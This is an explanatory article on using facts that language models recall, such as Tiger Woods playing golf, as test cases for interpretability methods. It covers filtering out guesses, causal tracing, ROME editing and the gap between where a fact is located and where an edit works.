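# Known Facts as Ground Truth for Evaluating Interpretability Methods

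## What is a known fact, and which part of it is ground truth?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network, such as the language model behind a chatbot, computes its output from its internal parts. Its methods produce hypotheses about what each part does. For example, a direction in the model's internal states might represent golf, or a slice of a weight matrix might link an athlete to a sport. One way to test such hypotheses is to use facts that the model reliably recalls. If a model completes "Tiger Woods plays the sport of" with "golf", a researcher can remove the part that supposedly carries this fact and check whether the model stops answering "golf" and whether it loses anything else.

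The test has to be indirect because nobody has a list of a network's true parts. A single neuron helps represent several concepts at once, and *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for methods that claim to separate those concepts, starts from this problem. Researchers therefore look for better units than neurons, but they have no true labels to check them against. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is why developers optimise stand-in measures instead. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) observes that anyone who knew the real circuit behind a behaviour (the components and connections that produce it) could compute a method's precision, the proportion of reported parts that are real, and its recall, the proportion of real parts that it reported. Toy models with a mechanism known by construction allow this, though *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu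 and colleagues, 2024) raises the concern that results on them may not carry over to realistic models.

### The triple and the prompt

Researchers write a factual association as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Tiger Woods, plays the sport of, golf). To elicit the object from a model, they give it a short text containing the subject and relation. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used this setup in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. The Woods example comes from *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* by Christensen and Smith (2025), who paired it with "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and checked that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, predicts the last word of both sentences.

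The triple has a direction. Meng and colleagues report that the link from the Space Needle to Seattle and the link from Seattle to the Space Needle need separate edits. A prompt that gives golf and asks for an athlete therefore tests a different association from one that gives the athlete and asks for the sport.

A triple can also be true but absent from the model. Meng and colleagues built a dataset, CounterFact, that pairs each true object with a false one. On a test set of 7,500 of its records, the unedited GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) gave the false object the higher probability about 22% of the time. A method can't find the mechanism that recalls a fact if the model doesn't recall it, so "known" has to mean known to a particular model. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) kept only the CounterFact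 queries that each of their models completed correctly, which left 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters). This kind of filter isn't enough on its own, because even a correct completion may be a good guess, as *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* argues.

### What happens between the prompt and the answer

The models in question are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At every position in the text, each layer adds two contributions to the vector that it receives. In Geva and colleagues' notation,

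$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the contribution of attention and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the contribution of a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The running sum is the residual stream.

Attention is the only component that moves information between positions, and it cannot draw on tokens to the right of the current one. At the final "of" in the Woods prompt, it can bring in what earlier layers computed at "Woods". The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by one weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last token into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 for GPT-2). The softmax function then turns these scores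 into probabilities, and "golf" should have the highest.

A model's weights are the entries of its matrices, and they stay the same for every prompt. Its activations are the vectors it computes anew for each prompt. Some methods for decomposing a model decompose its weights, while others decompose its activations.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works on activations. It is a separate network that takes an activation $x$, say the residual stream at "Woods", and rebuilds it from a small number of pieces:

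$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

The list $h$ is much longer than $x$, and the ReLU function sets its negative entries to zero. Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|h\|_1$. The first term penalises inaccurate copies of $x$, and the second pushes most entries of $h$ to zero. Each column of $W_D$ is a direction in activation space, and that direction together with its entry in $h$ is a feature. Neither term refers to the features that the model itself uses, because nobody can supply them. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE of unlimited width could in theory copy every activation perfectly with one active feature and explain nothing. They also describe feature absorption, a failure that occurs in practice. For example, a feature for "starts with S" may be active on 95% of the words that start with S but inactive on an arbitrary 5%, where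 more specialised features activate instead.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda train a transcoder to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, using a wider layer in which only a few units are active at a time. An SAE instead reproduces the activation it is given. *Circuit Tracing* uses a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which replaces all of a model's MLP layers and lets each feature write to every later layer. Researchers can then graph which features contributed to which others on a single prompt.

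Parameter decomposition works on the weights. It writes a weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

and each term of the sum is a subcomponent. Given an input $x$, a subcomponent measures how far $x$ points along $v_c$ and adds that amount of $u_c$ to the output, so it reads one direction and writes another. Plenty of sums reproduce the same matrix, and the weights alone do not show which sum matches what the model does, as Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, stress. A method has to add conditions. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, ask that the parts add up to the original weights, that each be simple, that as few as possible matter on any one input, and that a researcher can remove the remaining ones in any combination without disturbing the output. They applied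 this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Cao and colleagues, who tie each subcomponent to a feature in the activations, have decomposed single weight matrices in models as large as Qwen-3-8B. They also show that a transcoder fits their definition of a parameter decomposition, so the border between the two families is less firm than their names suggest.

The conditions on a parameter decomposition are stand-ins, as reconstruction error and sparsity are for an SAE. They are reasonable guesses about what a real mechanism would look like, but a decomposition could satisfy them and still not match how the model computes.

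### Answer, required change, mechanism

In a test on a known fact, "ground truth" can refer to the correct answer, how the answer must change when the subject or the relation changes, or the mechanism by which the model produces the answer. A known fact provides the first two but not the mechanism.

The correct answer is golf, and anyone can look it up. On its own, researchers can use it to grade the model but not the interpretability method, since a method that assigned roles to the model's parts at random would leave the completion just as correct. The answer does give them a quantity to track as they intervene on the model, such as the probability of "golf" or, as in Mueller and colleagues' circuit tests, the gap between the logits of two competing answers.

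We can use known facts to test methods when we know how the answer must change with the prompt. If Kobe Bryant replaces Tiger Woods, the answer must become basketball. If the prompt asks for Woods's birthplace instead of his sport, the answer must become California. A claim about a part of the model then implies a prediction that we can write down before running anything. Huang and colleagues state the rule for interchange interventions, which run the model on one prompt but give a part the value it had on another. Suppose a method claims that a feature carries a city's continent, and we run the model on a prompt about Paris with that feature set to its value from a prompt about Tokyo. The answer must switch to Asia if the Paris prompt asks for the continent, but remain French if it asks which language people speak there.

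This answer key, however, is derived from the claim being tested, not from the model's internals. Huang and colleagues concede that a model may not keep two attributes fully apart, in which case no feature could pass both halves of the test. A method may therefore fail because it missed the right part of the model or because the model has no such part. Comparing several methods on the same facts helps somewhat, because one success shows that the separation was possible. If they all fail, either explanation could still be correct.

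Published accounts of factual recall propose different mechanisms, and a list of correct sports and birthplaces can't show which is right. Meng and colleagues propose that MLPs in the middle layers recall the stored properties of a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues, using prompts from the same group's dataset, propose that early MLPs add many attributes to the subject's vector at once, and that attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention layer) in the upper layers then pick out the right one, often using subject-attribute links in their own weights. The two accounts overlap, but they place the decisive lookup in different components.

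A successful intervention does not establish the mechanism by itself either. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), argues that a controlled effect supports a causal claim about the manipulation, but that explaining the undisturbed computation takes further evidence. Bushnaq and colleagues remark in a footnote that before calling anything the "ground truth" mechanism of a network larger than a toy, one would have to accept that such networks have ground truth mechanisms.

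### Why facts, and which controls

A factual prompt has a definite answer, usually a single token, which a researcher can read after one pass through the model. Sometimes that token is only the start of the answer ("Wash" for "Washington", in Geva and colleagues' example), but it is normally enough to show which answer the model is giving. For most other behaviours, it is unclear exactly how the output should change after an intervention. For example, removing a supposed politeness feature doesn't imply any particular next sentence.

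Known facts are also available in large numbers. CounterFact has 21,919 records on 20,391 subjects, covering 34 relations with an average of 645 records each. *RAVEL* has 3,552 cities with six attributes each, along with Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Because each relation applies to many subjects, researchers can fit an explanation on some subjects and test it on others. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) treats "plays the instrument" as a single function that should lead from Miles Davis to the trumpet and from Carol Jantsch to the tuba.

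The most useful property of facts is that they share subjects and relations. Every triple has neighbours with the same relation and a different subject, or the same subject and a different relation, and these serve as controls. The table shows how removing a part of the model should affect its responses to four prompts if that part carries the association between Tiger Woods and golf.

| Prompt | Tiger Woods | Kobe Bryant |
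|---|---|---|
| "… plays the sport of" | golf: **must change** | basketball: must stay |
| "… was born in the state of" | California: must stay | Pennsylvania: must stay |

The top row uses the two prompts on which Christensen and Smith decomposed GPT-2 small. They also checked the effect of their edits on a synthetic set of 100 facts. The birthplace row is an illustration, and before relying on its two prompts, a researcher would have to confirm that the model completes both correctly.

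The pattern of failures suggests what the part does. If "basketball" becomes less likely along with "golf", the part probably serves sports in general. If "California" becomes less likely, the part may carry Woods's identity, on which everything else about him depends. If all four answers become much less likely, the intervention has most likely just broken the model. When Christensen and Smith set the whole first MLP layer of GPT-2 small to zero, the probability of "basketball" for Bryant fell to zero. They don't conclude that the layer stores the fact, because the model no longer works without this layer.

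The answer key depends on the claim being tested. A part said to carry the sport of any athlete should affect both cells of the top row and neither cell of the bottom row. A part said to identify Tiger Woods should affect both cells of the left column. Researchers therefore have to choose one of these descriptions before the test, because otherwise they could count almost any result as a success for the method.

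Four cells are still not enough, because a part that raises the probability of "golf" for every subject would pass all of them. The other three prompts have nothing to do with golf, so the test needs a second golfer to catch such a part. CounterFact's 82,650 neighbourhood prompts provide this control by asking about other subjects that share both the relation and the original object.

Controls close to the edited fact can reveal damage that unrelated controls miss. Meng and colleagues used both kinds to test MEND, an editing method that trains an auxiliary network to compute changes to the weights. On unrelated facts from a large pool, GPT-2 XL's accuracy was 24.2% before the edit and 24.1% after it. On the neighbourhood prompts, which are closer to the edited fact, the model preferred the true object to the newly inserted one in 78.1% of cases before the edit but only 37.9% after it. The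 two scores measure slightly different things.

In one of their examples of this damage, MEND inserted the false statement that Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine, and the model then also placed the physicist Robert Millikan in medicine. Meng and colleagues' own editing method left Millikan in astronomy, where GPT-2 XL had wrongly placed him before the edit. A "must stay" cell can thus show that an edit preserved the model's previous answer even when that answer was false. It counts as a known fact only if someone checked the answer before the edit.

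## How can one tell that a model recalls a fact and does not guess it?

Checking that a model gives the right answer before an edit does not show that it recalls the fact. GPT-2 XL continues the prompt "Giuseppe Angeli, who has a citizenship of" with "Italy". This matches the recorded answer, so the prompt appears on a list of facts "known" to GPT-2 XL, hosted online by the lab of Meng's co-author David Bau. But someone who had never heard of Angeli would also say Italy, because the name is Italian. GPT-2 XL goes on to write that Angeli "was arrested in the US in May". When it completes the same template for Gianni Ferrio, Jean-Pierre Van Rossem and Bhaktisiddhanta Saraswati, it writes that they were arrested too, so it may just be writing the opening of a crime report with a nationality that fits the name.

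If the model infers Italy from the name, it has no stored link between Angeli and Italy for a method to find. A method that correctly found no link would therefore fail the test, while one that pointed to a part of the model that responds to all Italian names would pass unless it was also tested on another Italian.

Researchers often call the list "known-1000", although it has 1,209 entries. Meng and colleagues produced many of its prompts by letting GPT-2 XL continue a template until it reached the right object, so the prompts don't always express the intended relation. One prompt labeled as ownership reads "Bundesautobahn 3, by the way, is the most popular route in", with "Germany" as the answer. Another is meant to test where the band Bhayanak Maut comes from, but its wording is "that was created in the wake of the 2008", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Mumbai" because it is describing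 the terror attacks.

In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues audited the whole list. Eight prompts contain the word "not", such as one stating that Louis Bonaparte's language "is not the language of the" French. They found a possible shortcut to the answer in 510 entries, including Angeli's. The shortcut was the wording of the prompt in 335 entries, the person's name in 155 and both in 20. The check on names applied to only 205 entries and flagged 175 of them, or 85% (the preprint gives 92.5%, which doesn't match its own counts). About 365 entries have a subject with low Wikipedia traffic, which the model is unlikely to have memorised. About 478 entries, or 40% of the list, have a popular subject and no obvious shortcut. Some of those could still be lucky guesses, because the list has only one prompt per fact and so can't show whether the model would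 give the same answer if the prompt were reworded.

### Four ways to complete a prompt

Saynova and colleagues distinguish four cases. In exact recall, the model has memorised the association and retrieves it. In heuristics recall, it relies on a shortcut, such as the apparent origin of a name. In guesswork, it gives an answer of the right type (a country, say) without confidence. In generic language modelling, the next word isn't a fact.

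Nobody can read off directly which of these a model is doing. PrISM, their recipe for building datasets, therefore collects prompts for which only one of the four is plausible:

- For exact recall, it takes popular real subjects and keeps correct answers that hold up across paraphrases and show no sign of a shortcut.
- For heuristics recall, it uses invented subjects from a fantasy name generator. GPT-2 XL cannot have memorised the citizenship of Serok Nuvrome, who doesn't exist, yet "Ukraine" is among its top three predictions for six of the seven wordings. PrISM keeps such confident answers if it can trace them to exactly one type of shortcut.
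- For guesswork, it takes obscure real subjects and keeps answers that reach the top three for only one wording.
- For generic language modelling, it cuts Wikipedia sentences off before an ordinary word.

Models also differ in which shortcuts they use, so Saynova and colleagues built separate datasets for GPT-2 XL and for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2.

They then checked whether two earlier findings about factual recall hold in all four cases. Meng and colleagues had used causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject and restores one internal state at a time to see which states bring the answer back. Geva and colleagues had blocked attention from the last token to the subject, which reduced the probability of the answer by 60%. The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL.

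| Case | Example | States that matter most in causal tracing | Probability lost after blocking attention to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" Singapore | middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token | 80% |
| Heuristics recall | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" Ukraine | no position stands out | little or none |
| Guesswork | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" Russia (correct: Berlin) | late layers at the prompt's last token | 40% |
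| Generic language modelling | "Benjamin later joined a number of other" clubs | late layers at the prompt's last token | 7% |

Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs store facts because they found a peak in those layers. Only exact recall clearly reproduces this peak, which supports their account in this respect. But when Saynova and colleagues mixed 330 exact-recall prompts with 340 heuristics and 330 guesswork prompts, the average showed the same peak, even though 67% of the prompts came from groups that don't clearly show it alone. They suggest that exact recall dominates the average because the model gives those answers higher probabilities. An average over a list like known-1000 may therefore describe only a minority of its prompts.

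The result for heuristics is surprising because a prediction based on a name should depend on the subject. The result may be partly explained by the group also including predictions based on the wording of the prompt. When Saynova and colleagues traced the two kinds separately, the last token of the prompt mattered more, relative to the subject, for predictions based on wording than for those based on names.

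They also trained a small neural network to tell from the causal-tracing results which of the four groups a prompt belonged to. It was right 72% of the time for GPT-2 XL and 78% and 74% for the two Llama models, where random guessing would score 25%. This suggests that a model's internals could help identify recall. However, the groups also differ in other ways, such as how probable the predicted word is, and the tracing results change when one looks only at low-probability predictions. They acknowledge that causal tracing alone can't show whether the model works differently in each case or the tracing method behaves differently on different data.

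### Building a filter

A researcher can turn these criteria into a filter for any proposed fact. For Tiger Woods and golf, it would work like this:

1. Write several paraphrases of the prompt that all end just before the object, such as "Tiger Woods plays the sport of" and "The sport that Tiger Woods plays is". PrISM has at least five for every relation. Discard predictions of the wrong type, such as "the".

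2. Set a threshold for confidence. PrISM requires the answer to be among the top three predictions for at least five paraphrases. That is lenient for an editing test, where "golf" should be the model's actual answer. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, are stricter. They write ten paraphrases, drop the three on which the model does worst, and require a score of at least 0.75 for open questions and 0.85 for multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

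3. Replace the subject with a pronoun to find the relation's default answer. If "golf" is among the ten likeliest words after "He plays the sport of", PrISM flags the original prediction. Basketball is probably a more common default than golf, so this check matters even more for the Kobe Bryant control.

4. Look for cues in the name. PrISM checks whether the answer overlaps with the subject's name, and for places and nationalities it also prompts the model with "[X] is a common name in the following country:". There is no standard prompt of this kind for sports, but one can substitute invented people with similar names. Even the Woods example needs this check, because a wood is a type of golf club. If the model assigns golf to everyone called Woods, the prompt is a poor test of what it knows about Tiger.

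5. Estimate how often the subject appears in the training data. Few developers publish those data, so PrISM uses Wikipedia page views from 2019 as a proxy and sets the cut-off at a score of 1,000.

The control prompts, such as the one about Bryant, have to pass the same filter.

A more graded version of the third step uses the noise from causal tracing. Saynova and colleagues compute what fraction of the answer's probability disappears when noise obscures the subject:

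$$\mathrm{TE}_{\text{norm}}(o) = \frac{P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{noised}}(o)}{P_{\text{clean}}(o)}$$

Here $P_{\text{clean}}(o)$ is the probability of the object $o$ on the normal prompt, and $P_{\text{noised}}(o)$ is its probability with the noise. A value near 1 means that the answer depends on the subject, and a value near 0 means that the rest of the prompt is enough. For 22 entries of the known-1000 list the value was negative, so hiding the subject made the answer more likely. Another 37 entries lost less than 40% of their probability. One of those prompts ends in "plays the sport of ice", so a model can predict "hockey" without any knowledge of the player. This measure can't replace the check on names, because noise hides Angeli's name along with his identity, and an answer inferred from the name would also become less likely.

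The filter can miss guesses. GPT-2 XL made 1,771 confident predictions about invented subjects that none of PrISM's checks for shortcuts flagged. For example, it linked the fictional Nina Schopenhauer to philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. The check on names covers only people. PrISM gives the Japanese origin of the music genre Shibuya-kei as an example of exact recall, but Shibuya is a district of Tokyo, so the model may have guessed the country from the name.

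A flag only shows that the model could have used a shortcut. PrISM's checks flag "MacApp, a product created by" because the wording already suggests Apple, but GPT-2 XL may well recall who made MacApp. In a test of an interpretability method, wrongly rejecting a fact usually does less harm than wrongly accepting one, because there are plenty of other facts to use, although it does change which facts remain.

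### Larger models recall rarer facts

A list of known facts also goes out of date when the model changes. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to school dropout prevention in rural areas. They scored every reference between 0 and 1 for whether it was real, accurate and relevant. For 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, an S-shaped curve described the average score on a topic:

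$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$P$ is the number of parameters and $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a proxy for how often the topic appears in the training data. Model size explained 42.1% of the variation in scores, and topic frequency explained a further 17.8%. The fitted values are $\alpha = 1.48$ and $\beta = 0.46$, so a model needs about twice as many parameters to make up for a tenfold drop in topic frequency.

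Larger models also recalled less prominent papers. The median paper that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter base version. The models that recalled the least filled in a template. For example, eight of the nine political science references from the smallest Llama were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. The author and title are real, so a lenient test could have counted all eight as recall.

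The curve may not hold for facts about sports and birthplaces, because a request for any ten references lets the model give those it remembers best, whereas a factual prompt requires one particular object. The study is also correlational, and the number of works on a topic is only a rough guide to what was in the training data. Still, the study is a good reason to rerun the filter for every model. PrISM's counts support this too, with 191 exactly recalled facts for GPT-2 XL but 580 and 601 for the two Llama models.

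### Known in which task?

A model can pass the filter with one kind of question and fail with another. Elhelo and colleagues followed OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published training checkpoints, as it learned 230 facts, and tested each fact in six formats, including sentence completion, open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If all formats drew on one store of facts, a model that could retrieve a fact in one format should also retrieve it in any other format it had already learned to handle. OLMo-3-7B failed to do this in 47.9% of the 1,031 cases where they could test it, and the failure rate for a 32-billion-parameter model was 50.3%.

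They then searched four other models for small sets of neurons and attention heads that matter for one fact in one format. In OLMo-2-7B, where the facts were the official languages of countries, removing the set for one format reduced accuracy on the fact in that format by between 29% and 89%, but reduced accuracy on the same fact in other formats, or on other facts in the same format, by at most 8%.

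The search was designed to find sets this selective, so its success doesn't mean that a model keeps a complete and separate copy of every fact for every format. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that parameters outside these sets may also contribute. But the result is hard to reconcile with each fact having a single location in the weights. So an ablation can seem to remove a fact that the model can still recover. When Gemma-2-9B answered questions about landmarks directly, removing the set for the format in use reduced accuracy by 20% to 72%. When the model could reason step by step first, accuracy fell by only 12% to 30%.

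"The model knows that Woods plays golf" should therefore mean that the model recalls this fact in the format used to test the interpretability method. Selecting facts with multiple-choice questions and then editing them using sentence completions would be especially risky. Facts that OLMo-3-7B first retrieved in one of the two multiple-choice formats carried over to formats other than true-or-false statements 3% to 42% of the time, compared with 40% to 90% for facts that it first retrieved by producing the answer itself.

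### The survivors are famous

A stricter filter leaves a less representative sample of facts. The popularity cut-off selects famous subjects by design, and requiring confident answers across many paraphrases probably favours them too. Elhelo and colleagues required good performance in every format, which left only 17 landmarks, 23 capitals and 22 official languages for OLMo-2-7B. They say that their findings mainly describe well-known facts.

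The checks introduce biases besides fame. The check on names removes people whose nationality matches their name, which is most people, and the check on default answers removes facts with common objects. A filtered list of citizenships would therefore contain few Italians with Italian names, even though the model may recall this fact about many of them.

It isn't clear whether testing on famous facts makes interpretability methods look better or worse than they are. Smith and colleagues propose that frequent facts leave a stronger signal in the model's internal states, which could make them easier for a method to find. But a model may also store a famous fact in several places, so removing one correctly identified part might barely affect the answer. In either case, a method's score on Tiger Woods is weak evidence of how it would do on an obscure golfer whose sport the model can only just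 recall.

Researchers can limit the damage by reporting results separately for more and less popular subjects instead of using a single cut-off. They can also use some of the rejected prompts as controls. The known-1000 list includes the singer Adriano Celentano, whom GPT-2 XL correctly identifies as a citizen of Italy. Suppose researchers use a method to find the part of the model that they claim links Celentano to Italy. They could remove this part and prompt the model about Celentano and several invented people with Italian names. If the model stops answering "Italy" for all of them, the part probably serves Italian names in general. If it stops only for Celentano, the claim is much more credible. This test doesn't require researchers to first discard every Italian with an Italian name.

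## What does an intervention on a known fact show?

Removing the part that supposedly links Celentano to Italy is an ablation. Researchers can also damage a run and then restore one part to its normal value, or give a part its value from a different prompt. These interventions support different claims, and a part can pass one test and fail another.

An ablation tests whether the model needs a part. Suppose that setting a part to zero, or to its average value, stops GPT-2 from completing "Tiger Woods plays the sport of" with "golf". The model then needed the part on that prompt, but the part may not have held the fact. It might instead help recognise the name or carry the answer to the last token, or it might be a part the model needs for nearly everything, such as the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small. An ablation that doesn't change the answer is also hard to interpret. *Is This the Subspace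 You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) points to evidence that components which normally do nothing can take over when another one is removed. The model may therefore keep answering "golf" even though the removed part used to produce that answer.

Restoration tests whether one part of the model is enough to bring the answer back. Researchers hide Woods's name with noise so that the model stops answering "golf", then reset one internal state to its normal value. If "golf" returns, that state contains enough information for the rest of the model to work out the answer. The state itself may have nothing to do with sport. For example, if the subject's name were a single token, restoring that token's vector before the first layer would undo the noise completely, although at that point the vector only identifies the name.

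An interchange intervention tests whether a component carries the information that decides between two answers. In Makelov and colleagues' example, the model completes "The Colosseum is in" while one component is set to the value it had on "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component carries something that distinguishes the two landmarks. That could be the city or the landmark's identity, which later layers use to look up the city. Asking about other attributes of the same landmarks can distinguish these possibilities.

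### Causal tracing

The best-known use of restoration is causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. For each fact, they ran the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the normal prompt, and the researchers record its internal state at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise is three times as large as the usual variation between such vectors, so the model will probably give a wrong answer.
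3. In the corrupted run with restoration, they add the same noise but replace the state at one token and one layer with its recorded clean value. Everything after that point runs normally.

Let $P[o]$ be the probability of the correct object in the clean run, $P_*[o]$ its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,\,\text{clean } h}[o]$ its probability after restoring the state $h$. The total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of the state are

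$$\mathrm{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \mathrm{IE}(h) = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h}[o] - P_*[o]$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that the probability of "golf" is 0.80 in the clean run and 0.05 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 0.75. If restoring a middle-layer state at "Woods" raises the probability to 0.45, the indirect effect of that state is 0.40, a little over half of the total. If restoring a state at "sport" raises it only to 0.06, the indirect effect is 0.01. The indirect effects of different states don't have to add up to the total effect, because neighbouring layers contain much of the same information and restoring either can bring back the same answer.

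Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 factual statements for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, almost half. When they restored only the MLP contributions at that token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 points for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

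They also tested whether the early states matter in themselves or because MLPs process them later. They restored a clean state but held the MLPs at that token to their outputs from the corrupted run. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Doing the same with attention produced no such change. This is better evidence for the role of the middle MLPs than the restoration results alone, because it partly rules out the explanation that the restored states merely identify the subject.

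### Testing the location by editing it

Meng and colleagues then tested their account by changing the weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP as a memory that returns a value $v$ when it receives a key $k$, so that $Wk \approx v$. The key stands for the subject and the value for what the model recalls about it. To make GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME proceeds in three steps:

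1. It computes a key $k_*$ by averaging the MLP's hidden activation at the last token of "Space Needle" over 50 short random texts that end in the name.
2. It searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP outputs it at that token. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing.
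3. It adds a rank-one matrix to $W$:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. Meng and colleagues estimate the matrix $C$ from Wikipedia text. It describes how keys usually vary, and including it keeps the change in the outputs for other keys small.

On a test with 10,000 statements, editing GPT-2 XL with ROME raised the rate of desired answers from 22.2% to 99.8%, and from 21.3% to 88.1% when the prompt was a paraphrase. ROME also worked best on average in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, where causal tracing had found its peak. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as support for their claim that the middle MLPs store facts.

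### Newer models

These results come from GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, and don't hold for all architectures. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts that each model completed correctly. At the last token of the subject, restoring early MLPs had the largest effects in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring early attention layers also had a large effect.

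A second experiment gave a different result. Choe and colleagues restored a clean state but kept some attention or MLP layers at their corrupted values, and measured how much of the restored effect disappeared. They chose the layers where each component type's effects were most concentrated.

| Model | Effect lost when attention stays corrupted | Effect lost when MLPs stay corrupted |
|---|---|---|
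| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

On this measure, MLPs matter far more than attention in all four models, including the two based on Qwen. Choe and colleagues think the measure underestimates attention, because information can take another route when one attention layer is unavailable. They therefore ablated five consecutive attention or MLP layers at a time, setting their output to zero at the subject's last token. They then counted how many of the model's 50 most likely tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Ablating early attention layers greatly reduced this count in the Qwen-based models, and they concluded that attention contributes more than MLPs to recall in these models.

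That conclusion goes further than the three experiments allow. One of them points to MLPs even in Qwen, and the ablation measures how many related words the model still favours, not whether it gives the right answer. It is also unclear whether the attention layers hold facts. At the last token of a name, early attention can gather the name's earlier tokens, so ablating it may prevent the model from recognising the subject. Choe and colleagues suggest that differences in how models split names into tokens are a possible cause, but leave the question open.

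The differences also don't follow model families neatly. LLaMA-3.2-3B depended on early attention in the ablation test, restoring early attention had a clear effect in GPT-2 Large, and the results for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model were inconsistent. A researcher who needs to know where a model recalls facts therefore has to test that model itself, ideally with more than one kind of intervention.

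### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues averaged the results of tracing and editing over many facts before comparing them, while *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared them fact by fact. If a successful edit confirms where the model stores a fact, editing a layer should work better for facts that causal tracing locates in that layer than for facts it locates elsewhere.

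They used GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and 652 CounterFact facts that it completed correctly. For each fact and layer, they computed what fraction of the lost probability returned when they restored the MLP outputs in a window of five layers. They then used ROME to insert a false object at one of nine layers and scored the edit as a fraction of the largest possible improvement:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(o_{\text{false}}) - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}$$

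At layer 6, the standard choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

One reason for caution is that ROME hardly ever failed. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Further experiments by Hase and colleagues make this explanation less convincing. They tried four editing methods and several goals besides inserting a false fact, such as erasing the model's belief that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain or making the model more confident of it. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in editing success, which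 left much more for tracing to predict. Even so, adding the tracing effect increased the variation explained by at most 3.2 percentage points.

Tracing helped most when they trained the model to answer "Spain" while noise obscured the university's name. This task has little practical use, but it closely imitates causal tracing. The choice of layer still mattered much more than the tracing results. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them. They tested only short English prompts and no models larger than GPT-J.

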